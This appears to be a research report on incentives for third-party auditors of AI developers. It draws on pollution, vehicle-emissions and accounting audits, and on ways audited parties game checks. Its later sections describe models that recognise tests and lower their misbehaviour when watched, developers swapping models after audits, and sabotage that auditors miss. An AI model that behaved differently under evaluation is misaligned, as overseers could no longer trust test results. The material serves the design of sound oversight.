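With a cost gap of 1 and a low-quality detection rate of 50%, the payment would have to exceed 1.33. Squaring the detection rate fits a case where an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both of two competing developers.

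The vigilant payment is weaker in the other two rows. When developers always comply, a low-quality auditor keeps the full 1.2 and does better than a high-quality one. Auditors can therefore grow complacent after a long period of compliance, and violations can return. This is one reason some auditors in the simulations remained low quality.

When developers break the rules no matter what the auditor does, a high-quality auditor misses too many violations to cover its costs. Bova et al. regard this as an advantage over a government regulator with a fixed detection rate, because auditors stop investing in auditing and the government stops paying for it if it doesn't change developers' behaviour. But an evaluator's findings can be useful even when they don't deter anyone, for instance if they lead a developer to fix a fault it didn't know about.

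The journal version also tests a mixture of the two payments. Making 20% of the incentive a bounty destroyed the system, while 10% did little damage. The arithmetic suggests that the larger bounty left too little vigilant payment, rather than that bounties corrupt auditors even in small amounts. If the total stays at 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which is less than the cost gap of 1. A 10% bounty leaves 1.08, which is still enough. A government that added a small bounty on top of a full vigilant payment might therefore do no harm.

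In this model, the detection rate can be too high. With a payment of 1.2, a rate of about 60% came closest to deterring only the violations that society would want to prevent. Higher rates also deterred developers from taking risks that are worthwhile in the model because they bring useful technology sooner. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The 60% figure depends heavily on how the model measures social welfare. The basic version adds up the AI companies' payoffs and leaves out harm to everyone else. When Bova et al. add large harms to outsiders, for example 20% of the social benefit of getting new AI capabilities early, auditing improves welfare in many more situations. Over-regulation then matters much less, and higher detection rates are easier to justify. Even where detection is too high, they prefer lighter penalties to weaker tests, because a lighter penalty still allows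 the fault to be found and corrected.

The simulations also assume more developers than there are at the frontier of AI. Vigilant payments reduced violations less with 10 developers than with 50. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, though the model leaves out competition between auditors.

### When misses stay hidden

The vigilant payment depends on the government eventually discovering the misses, which it always does in the basic model. Bova et al. acknowledge that discovering them requires a government that knows the latest AI systems well and can monitor companies and incidents independently.

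Suppose instead that only a share *d* of misses comes to light. A low-quality auditor then keeps its payment with probability 1 − *d*, and high quality is worth its cost only if

payment > cost gap / *d*.

With the paper's numbers, a payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of them, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. The government would have to pay this to every auditor, including those whose clients all comply.

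Delay has a similar effect. If every miss came to light, but only after nine years, as with the Challenger component, an auditor that discounts future money at 10% a year would value the loss of its payment at 42% of face value. The payment would then have to exceed 2.4. A government could hold the money back for the nine years, but few small evaluators could wait that long to be paid.

Discovering a violation also isn't enough to show that the auditor was at fault. The rule is meant to penalise auditors for missing violations they should have found, but field studies cited by Adan and colleagues report that auditors lack shared standards. Without a standard for how many trials to run or which tools to give a model, a careless auditor could argue that anyone would have missed the violation.

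If the government took the payment back after every miss, it would drive out good auditors as well. An auditor that catches 60% of violations misses 40% of those that honest developers don't know about. With a payment of 1.2 and a cost of 1, the auditor would lose money if more than about 42% of its clients had an unknown violation and every miss was later discovered.

The government could add a penalty for misses, which would let it pay every auditor less. In one simulation by Bova et al., a large enough penalty eliminated low-quality auditing except where the risks were lowest. They warn that good auditors must be unlikely to incur the penalty, or none will take part.

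*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a way to penalise bad auditors without waiting for an incident. Several auditors vote on whether a skill, a package of instructions and code that extends what an AI agent can do, is malicious. Each auditor puts up a deposit, and those who vote with the minority lose money. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, fully honest auditors nearly doubled their holdings over 600 rounds, and auditors who were right 80% of the time also made a profit.

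This scheme removes the need for later discovery, but it assumes that the majority is right. If most auditors use the same tests, they will miss the same faults, and an auditor with a better test would lose its deposit for reporting a real fault that the others missed. The scheme is therefore better at punishing dishonest votes than at rewarding detection power, and it could discourage auditors from looking for faults that others are unlikely to find.

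### Planting violations to test the auditor

A principal who can't wait for missed problems to surface can plant some for the evaluator to find. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that all is well, he can make that report without counting. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

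To solve this, Ann takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Several organisations use similar methods. Airport security managers add images of bombs to baggage scans, and police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Companies that pay people online to judge the quality of images mix in some images whose quality they already know.

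Rahman also works out how much such a contract has to pay. If a share *q* of cases is planted and a proper check costs *c*, the auditor receives *c*/*q* for correctly reporting a planted violation and *c*/(1 − *q*) for correctly reporting that a case is clean. For example, if a check costs $100,000 and 5% of cases are planted, the two payments are $2 million and about $105,000. An auditor that always reports "clean" without checking earns $100,000 on average. One that checks earns $200,000 on average and spends $100,000, so it also nets $100,000. Slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice.

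The payment for catching a planted violation grows without limit as planted cases become rarer, and would reach $10 million if 1% of cases were planted. It must also be larger if the test is imperfect. If 5% of cases were planted, an auditor whose proper test catches 60% of them would need about $3.3 million for each one it catches and about $175,000 for each correct clean report. A regulator could avoid such large payments by planting more cases or by making the auditor's licence depend on its results.

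Leading AI models are audited too rarely for planting whole cases at a low rate to work. If 5% of audits were planted, an evaluator that conducts five audits a year would meet one every four years on average. Planting faults within each audit would be more practical, for example by altering 10 of several hundred logs or adding 10 documents that contradict the developer's claims. If auditors had to find at least 4 of the 10 faults to pass, a careless auditor with 10% detection power would pass about 1% of the time, and one with 60% power would fail about 5% of the time, assuming each detection is independent.

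Ten faults would give only a rough estimate of detection power. If an auditor found six, its true power could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The test would therefore be good at identifying auditors that barely looked but poor at ranking the rest.

Planting a fault in the model itself would take more work, because someone would have to train a version with a known fault and give it to the auditor as the ordinary version. This is a positive control that the auditor doesn't know about, so it tests the auditor's diligence as well as its method. The fault need not be dangerous. Rahman notes that Ann's kind of test can reduce output if it means asking a worker to stop working, and suggests planting something that doesn't interrupt the work, such as a change in the colour of his socks. A model could similarly have a harmless hidden behaviour, such as giving a particular wrong date in response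 to a rare phrase. But an auditor's success at finding harmless behaviour might be little evidence that it can find a model that conceals dangerous knowledge.

The scheme also fails if the auditor learns where the planted faults are. In Rahman's main example, the worker could tell the monitor what the owner had asked him to do, and both could then avoid any effort. An AI developer that helped prepare a planted model could give an auditor the same kind of hint. A government institute or another evaluator could plant the faults instead, but it would need deep access to the model.

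Under Ann's rule, Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when Ann has taken nothing, even if someone else has stolen from the till. An AI auditor paid this way would lose money by reporting a real violation that nobody had planted. Before using the rule, an AI regulator would have to change it so that such reports are investigated and the auditor is paid for those the regulator confirms.

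Planted faults would also give evaluators feedback they rarely get. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, the organisers told auditors the right answer after each final submission. But *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* warns that in practice, auditors may never find out whether a suspicious case was sabotage.

### Can reputation or a sense of mission replace payment rules?

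Auditors may work hard without special payments because they would lose their other clients after a public failure. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that this gives large audit firms a reason to do better work. Suppose each client brings in $200,000 of profit a year. A firm with 40 clients risks $8 million a year if it loses its reputation, while a firm with 3 clients risks $600,000. The large firm can also refuse a demand from any one client more easily, because that client provides only 2.5% of its profit.

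In the effort model, an evaluator with a better reputation loses more from a failure, but only if the failure is exposed. Reputation therefore gives evaluators little reason to work harder where misses seldom come to light. DeAngelo's argument is also harder to apply to leading AI developers because there are few of them. An evaluator that specialises in their models might have only four or five possible clients, and losing any one of them would hurt.

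Reputation can also act as an implicit bounty on violations. Bova and colleagues warn that if auditors earn trust mainly by catching violations, auditors who deter them will appear to have achieved nothing. They suggest designing reputation systems to reward truthfulness instead. Planted tests could help, because an auditor could use the results to show its ability even when all its clients complied.

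Many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff want to reduce the risks they test for. The effort model can include this motive as a benefit that the auditor gets from each violation it finds, whether or not anyone checks its work. In the earlier example, effort fell from 0.25 to 0.05 when the chance of exposure fell from 50% to 10%. An auditor that valued each violation it found at $4 million would still choose an effort of 0.25 at the lower rate. A sense of mission could therefore raise effort as much as a fivefold increase in checking, though nobody has measured how much AI evaluators value what they find.

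There is some evidence that not everyone cheats when they can. *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, tested the theory that employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever it pays. In their field experiment, call-centre employees faced different amounts of checking. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, some employees cheated much more when there was less checking, but many did not. Those who did tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. The experiment studied individual employees, so it is better evidence about an evaluator's staff than about the managers who set its budget.

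Mission-driven evaluators face other pressures. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that some of the same funders support evaluators and the policy organisations that campaign for more evaluations. He credits safety-focused funding with sustaining evaluators when there was little commercial demand for their work, but thinks the shared funding makes them an easy political target. He would prefer for-profit evaluators with less attachment to a cause, hired by governments or civil society groups that have no stake in the evaluation business. This would remove one conflict of interest but make the evaluators more dependent on good payment rules.

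Leicht also describes an incentive that works against leniency. Evaluators have a reason to look for frightening new abilities, because these attract attention from journalists and on social media. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves half the time, so evaluators have little reason to measure the rate carefully. Developers can benefit too, because a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also publicity for its programming ability.

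This is an opinion piece without data on how often it happens, but the argument is plausible and suggests that not every evaluator will be tempted to find nothing. The two pressures are unlikely to cancel out because they affect different tests. An impressive result about a model's abilities can suit both the evaluator and the developer. A finding that the developer kept incomplete records brings both of them less publicity, and the developer would have good reason to resent it. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate dangerous abilities while testing safeguards and compliance too lightly.

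Too little is public about AI evaluators' finances to show which pressure is stronger. The terms described earlier, such as those of Transluce's unpaid work at OpenAI, don't show how the same evaluator would perform under a different fee or deadline. The sabotage experiment doesn't show whether a bonus would have improved detection, because its 25 participants were not paid for successful detection.

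## What happened when other industries changed who picks, pays and checks the auditor?

Factories, car owners and listed companies often choose and pay the organisations that check them, as many AI developers do. In a few cases, researchers or governments have changed this arrangement or added a second check on the auditor. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

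### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant picks and pays the auditor, though the regulator can strike off auditors that file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

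*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the usual price of an audit was too low to cover a proper one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported.

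The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

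Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

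The table combines eight air and water pollutants and treats the back-checks as the truth.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible detection power | 35% | 86% |

The last row divides the auditors' figure by the back-check figure. The result is an upper bound because some of the violations auditors reported may have been false alarms. Auditors may also have known about violations they left out, but the regulator would be just as badly informed as if they had missed them.

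Some false reporting continued after the reform. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings at reformed plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. But audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution at reformed plants than at the others, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the results.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. Standard deviations allow pollutants with different units to be averaged. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would take the average from 191 to about 148 milligrams per litre, still far above the limit of 30. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Part of the estimated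 fall in pollution comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, the estimate shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. This fits the deterrence condition that better detection changes behaviour only if the penalty is large enough.

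### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If the regulator back-checked the audits but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

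Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling during the first year. But the researchers introduced this pay at every reformed plant at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence also supports back-checks. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the usual arrangement, perhaps because they realised someone might check those reports too.

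The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that the effect could fade over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and the reform did not significantly change this.

### Fixed prices and lenient car inspections in New York

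New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose the testing station. Stations therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Most also sell repairs, so a driver's future business may be worth far more than the test fee of $11 or $27.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first nearby competitor had an effect about three times as large.

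The study was observational, so cars in areas with many stations might have been cleaner to begin with. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at those stations did not rise with the number of competitors nearby, which makes it more likely that competition for customers explains the result at the other stations.

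A stricter test seems to have removed the effect of competition on pass rates. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars could have only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and had close to zero effect for the newer ones.

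An AI regulator could similarly make a test harder to manipulate without changing who pays for it, for example by requiring evaluators to keep complete logs. New York's experience also suggests that a fixed fee does little to keep auditors honest if the client can still choose the auditor. Inspecting the stations did not eliminate leniency either, although in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

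### Who pays for factory inspections, and who carries them out

Large brands often require their suppliers to meet a code of conduct on working conditions and have auditors inspect the factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) studied nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the brand paid for the audit, and when members of the audit team had visited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations.

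*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, but those with higher educational qualifications did not find significantly more. If this holds for AI, training evaluators to look for particular kinds of failure may help more than hiring evaluators with stronger academic records.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody repeated the inspections to check how many violations there really were. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, and a second visit may find less because the factory fixed what the first one found. The results on training are harder to explain by differences in factory conditions, unless buyers send their best auditors to the worst factories.

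### Public inspection of accounting firms

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected those auditors. Every year it examines a selection of audits at the largest audit firms and publishes the results. Its main measure, the deficiency rate, is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

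An audit can therefore be deficient without missing an error, since the company's accounts may be correct even if the auditor barely checked them. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rates do not apply to a firm's work as a whole.

The table shows the six largest firms' rates from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

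| Year of inspection | Big Four combined | BDO | Grant Thornton |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

EY, whose own rate fell from 28% to 5% in the last year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. He calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Meanwhile, the government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and financial penalties halved.

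Kramer acknowledges that his explanation is speculative, since the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The published rates cannot show whether he is right, because better audits and weaker inspections would both lower them. Readers of these reports have the same problem as readers of a clean AI audit. A second team could repeat some of the inspections, but someone would then have to trust that team.

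### Evidence that reputation can discipline auditors

The American figures also give some evidence that publicity disciplines audit firms. The PCAOB published the improved 2024 results in March 2025, before the government replaced its board, so a more lenient new board cannot explain them. BDO had the worst rate of the six firms in 2023, at 86%, and improved the most. It might have improved somewhat after such a bad year anyway, but it also had a strong reason to avoid another rate that high.

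The Big Four's deficiency rate had earlier risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, even though the PCAOB was publishing its findings, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Either the audits got worse or the PCAOB's inspectors became stricter.

Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. They expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large audit firms, as DeAngelo's argument about lost clients suggests. But they add, citing recent American history, that even a very concentrated market does not reliably produce good audits without oversight.

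The threat of bad publicity can also affect the audited companies. In a separate study of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved working conditions more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and their buyers cared more about it. Improvements were also larger when auditors were highly trained, especially if they took a cooperative approach.

### What carries over to AI audits

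Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days apart should get similar results, but two honest AI evaluators may not. A different token limit alone can change the result, as it did in AISI's cyber tests. If a back-check's result differs from the original, the first evaluator might have been careless, or the second might just have allowed the model more tokens.

A regulator could require both teams to use the same procedure. The back-check would then show whether the first team had followed it, but both teams would miss anything the procedure did not cover.

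A back-check can still show that an evaluator was wrong to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, if a second team gets the model to do what the first team said it could not. A regulator could therefore reduce an evaluator's pay for a miss that a back-check exposed. But it could not treat agreement between two evaluators as proof of accuracy, since both may have missed the ability.

The PCAOB's measure may be easier to copy than Gujarat's because it does not require knowing the correct result. An inspector could check whether an AI evaluator had enough evidence for its conclusion by looking in the logs at how many trials it ran, which tools the model had and whether a higher token limit changed the result. This would catch an evaluator that barely tested the model. It would be less useful when an evaluator followed good practice but had no test for a particular fault.

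Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, so a developer would keep meeting the same ones and could still reward leniency with future access. Each new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of time, but the factory audits are some reason to limit how long the relationship lasts. Central payment would be the easiest part of the reform to adopt because it needs neither a large pool of auditors nor an agreed true value. But New York's experience suggests that it would achieve little if developers still chose their evaluators.

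Governments could avoid some of these problems by testing AI systems themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do this in other industries. The nine were:

- aircraft safety
- radio devices
- medical software
- company accounts
- financial securities
- large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
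- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the power grid

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. They were heavily involved in auditing aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the checks on radio devices and company accounts, where there was far more to audit and less potential for harm.

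On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in AI evaluations that both concern critical risks and require access to a model's internal workings. They would leave checks of company governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks to private auditors under public oversight. They roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

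Stein and colleagues compare how governments have divided the work, but they say they did not measure effectiveness, so we can't tell from their comparison which division finds the most violations. They accept auditors chosen by the audited company where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. But Gujarat's pollution readings and New York's emissions tests were standardised too, and the auditors still passed many violations. Standardisation allowed someone else to repeat the test, but this helped in Gujarat only once the engineering colleges began doing so.

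Stein and colleagues also describe how public bodies in aviation and several other industries learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and then gradually handed some auditing to private firms. AI regulators could follow the same order, but they would need to keep enough skilled staff after the handover to repeat some of the private auditors' tests.

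## How do developers adapt to an audit, and how should limited checks be spread?

Even a diligent and honest auditor can miss a violation if the developer has prepared for the test, because the results may not reflect how the system behaves outside the audit. The developer may also guess which risks the auditor will check and neglect the rest.

### Passing without complying

Some systems behave differently when tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this, but researchers uncovered it by measuring exhaust from moving cars.

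The earlier formulas for detection power assume that a fault appears as often in the test as in use. If a model that gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 100 recognises the test and cuts that rate to 1 in 100,000, the power of a 300-prompt test falls from 95% to 0.3%. (An AI system may also learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.)

A company can also adapt to an audit by watching what the auditor looks for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam adverts it found. Scams that didn't match these searches could stay up.

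A developer can give auditors one model and users another. It can also, without deceiving anyone, concentrate its safety work on whatever the auditor measures. If it trains a model to refuse every kind of request in a published test and neglects other dangers, the test results will be genuine but will overstate how safe the model is.

### When the developer can change the system after the audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer that answers every audit query honestly and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to those queries, because the auditor could ask them again. It can answer any other query differently, as far as that type of model allows.

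If a lender uses a single income cut-off, an auditor can work out the whole rule with a few well-chosen queries. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern, so an auditor may learn nothing about one applicant from its answer about another. The 2024 paper proves that when a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries protects better than random sampling against the developer switching models after the audit.

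Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, half from each of two groups. An auditor queries 500 from each group and finds equal approval rates. The lender could then switch to a model that gives those 1,000 applicants the same decisions but approves everyone else in one group and rejects everyone else in the other. The groups' approval rates would then differ by 90 percentage points, and the lender could do this whichever 500 applicants the auditor chose from each group.

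The proof covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups and assumes worst-case behavior by the developer. Random sampling still gives an accurate picture of the model that was running during the audit. But choosing test cases adaptively, which saved many trials in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, protects no better than random sampling against a switch to a model this flexible. An auditor worried about a switch needs checks after release or evidence of which model the developer is running.

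Later work considers developers that falsify their answers during the audit. According to the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, research from 2025 showed that auditors can detect this if they already know something about the right answers and the developer doesn't know exactly what they know. Without such knowledge, small manipulations are easy to hide. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, a developer can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

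The auditor can include some queries whose true answers it already knows, for example because it asked them earlier through the public service. If the developer changes *m* of *n* answers, and there are *k* of these verification queries, the chance of exposing the manipulation is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ,

where *q* is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a verification query. With two changed answers in 400, even 50 unrecognisable verification queries would expose the developer only 22% of the time.

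Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit queries in a much larger set. The developer must answer the whole set and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read the answers it wants without revealing which ones it has read.

The developer can no longer adjust just enough answers to pass. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 10 points and the true gap is 11. In a random sample of 400, the measured gap will typically differ from the true one by about 5 points. To pass about 95% of the time, the developer would have to falsify roughly 18 answers in every 400, shrinking the gap in the larger set to about 2 points. The same 50 verification queries would then expose the falsification about 90% of the time. The developer has to answer many more questions than the auditor will read, so the protocol only works if the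 developer cooperates or a regulator can compel it to.

### Checking which model users receive

Many people use AI models through gateways, companies that resell access to models from several developers. A gateway can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial gateways in which about 46% of the services tested failed a check of the model's identity.

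IRIS tests whether a service is running the genuine model by asking it for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases. IRIS collects answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then scores each answer from the suspect service by how unusual it would be for the genuine model. A string of text gives IRIS more information than the yes-or-no predictions in the access study by Goyal and colleagues.

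If the service has replaced the model completely, every answer provides evidence, so IRIS averages the scores. If the service sends only some requests to the substitute, most answers are genuine and would dilute the average, so IRIS instead counts the answers unusual enough to be suspicious.

Suppose 60% of the substitute's answers look suspicious. The table shows how many queries an auditor needs for 80% detection power, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

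| Share of requests sent to the substitute | If the genuine model never gives suspicious answers | If 5% of its answers look suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% | 9 | about 25 |
| 10% | 27 | about 140 |
| 1% | 268 | about 10,000 |

In the middle column, a swap one-tenth as common takes about ten times as many queries, because the auditor only has to see one suspicious answer. In the last column, the auditor has to distinguish a raised rate from the normal 5%. A 1% swap raises the rate only to 5.55%, which takes very many queries to detect.

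IRIS estimates how many queries it needs from a small pilot with known models, and fixes the number before it queries the suspect service. In tests on Qwen3 models, it distinguished genuine from substitute models with an AUROC of 0.99. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These partial-swap results cover only pairs of models whose answers to its questions differed enough to tell them apart well. When IRIS had samples from the substitute, it also estimated the substitute's share of requests to within 4 percentage points.

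A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. IRIS compared 15 pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model and found real differences in 14. These differences came from numerical precision and the software used to run the model. A regulator would have to decide whether its requirements allow these differences.

Someone auditing a developer could use the same idea by saving answers from the audited model and later comparing them with answers from the public service. The calculation assumes that the service swaps in a different model on randomly chosen requests. If the service recognised requests for random strings and always sent them to the genuine model, more queries would not help detect the swap.

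### What happens when audits are repeated on a known schedule

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a compliance figure twelve times, equivalent to every six months for six years. The simulated auditor checks some of these reports against the true figure. The table shows the average number of reports before the first one it caught. Runs in which it caught nothing count as 12.

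| What the company does | One check, on the sixth report | Every third report | Four reports chosen at random | Every third report, with a minimum sample size | Fifth and ninth reports, then every report after a suspicious one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overstates every figure by 5 points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reports the best of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Reports an old figure | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
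| Overstates by 5 points and shrinks the sample | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| Overstates by 5 points only when no check is due | never | never | never | never | never |

Catching a false report early does not necessarily stop the rest. Against a simulated company that overstated every figure, even after being caught, a fixed schedule of checking every third report gave the first detection sooner than the last policy in the table. But the last policy checked every report after its first detection, so only four of the twelve went unchecked, compared with eight under the fixed schedule.

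The company in the fourth row avoids detection by basing its figure on 100 people instead of 1,000. The auditor allows for random error, which is larger in a small sample. For a figure near 50%, the permitted difference rises from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points, enough to hide a 5-point overstatement. A minimum sample of 500 prevents this, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 people to report on.

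The company in the last row knows which reports the auditor will check, because even the randomly chosen schedule was public in these simulations. When Burnat and Davidson kept the schedule secret, a company that overstated every figure was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 reports on average. A company that guessed which reports to keep honest was also caught every time, after 2.1 reports on average.

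Repeated checks also make honest companies more likely to be wrongly flagged. When an honest company's figures contained ordinary sampling error, each check gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Over four checks, between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest companies had at least one false alarm. The usual correction divides the 5% allowance among the four checks, so each requires stronger evidence. This reduced the overall false alarm rate to at most 6.5%.

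The correction delayed some detections. Under the policy of checking every third report, a company that chose the best of five estimates submitted an average of 4.2 reports before detection, up from 2.7. This delay may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

These results come from invented strategies and numbers, and the researchers chose some of the numbers to make the strategies work. The simulation has no costs or fines, so it cannot show which strategy a real company would prefer.

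### One check and two risk areas

An auditor may also have to choose which risks to check. Suppose it has time to examine only one area before each release, either a model's cyber safeguards or its biological safeguards. Neglecting either area saves the developer $10 million, and the penalty for being caught is $40 million per area. If the developer has neglected an area, a check there detects it 80% of the time. Under the deterrence condition, the developer complies in an area if its chance of being caught there is at least 20%.

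| Auditor's policy | Chance of being caught neglecting cyber safeguards | Chance of being caught neglecting biological safeguards | What the developer does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Always check cyber safeguards | 80% | 0% | Neglects biological safeguards |
| Alternate, with cyber due next | 80% | 0% | Neglects biological safeguards until the next release |
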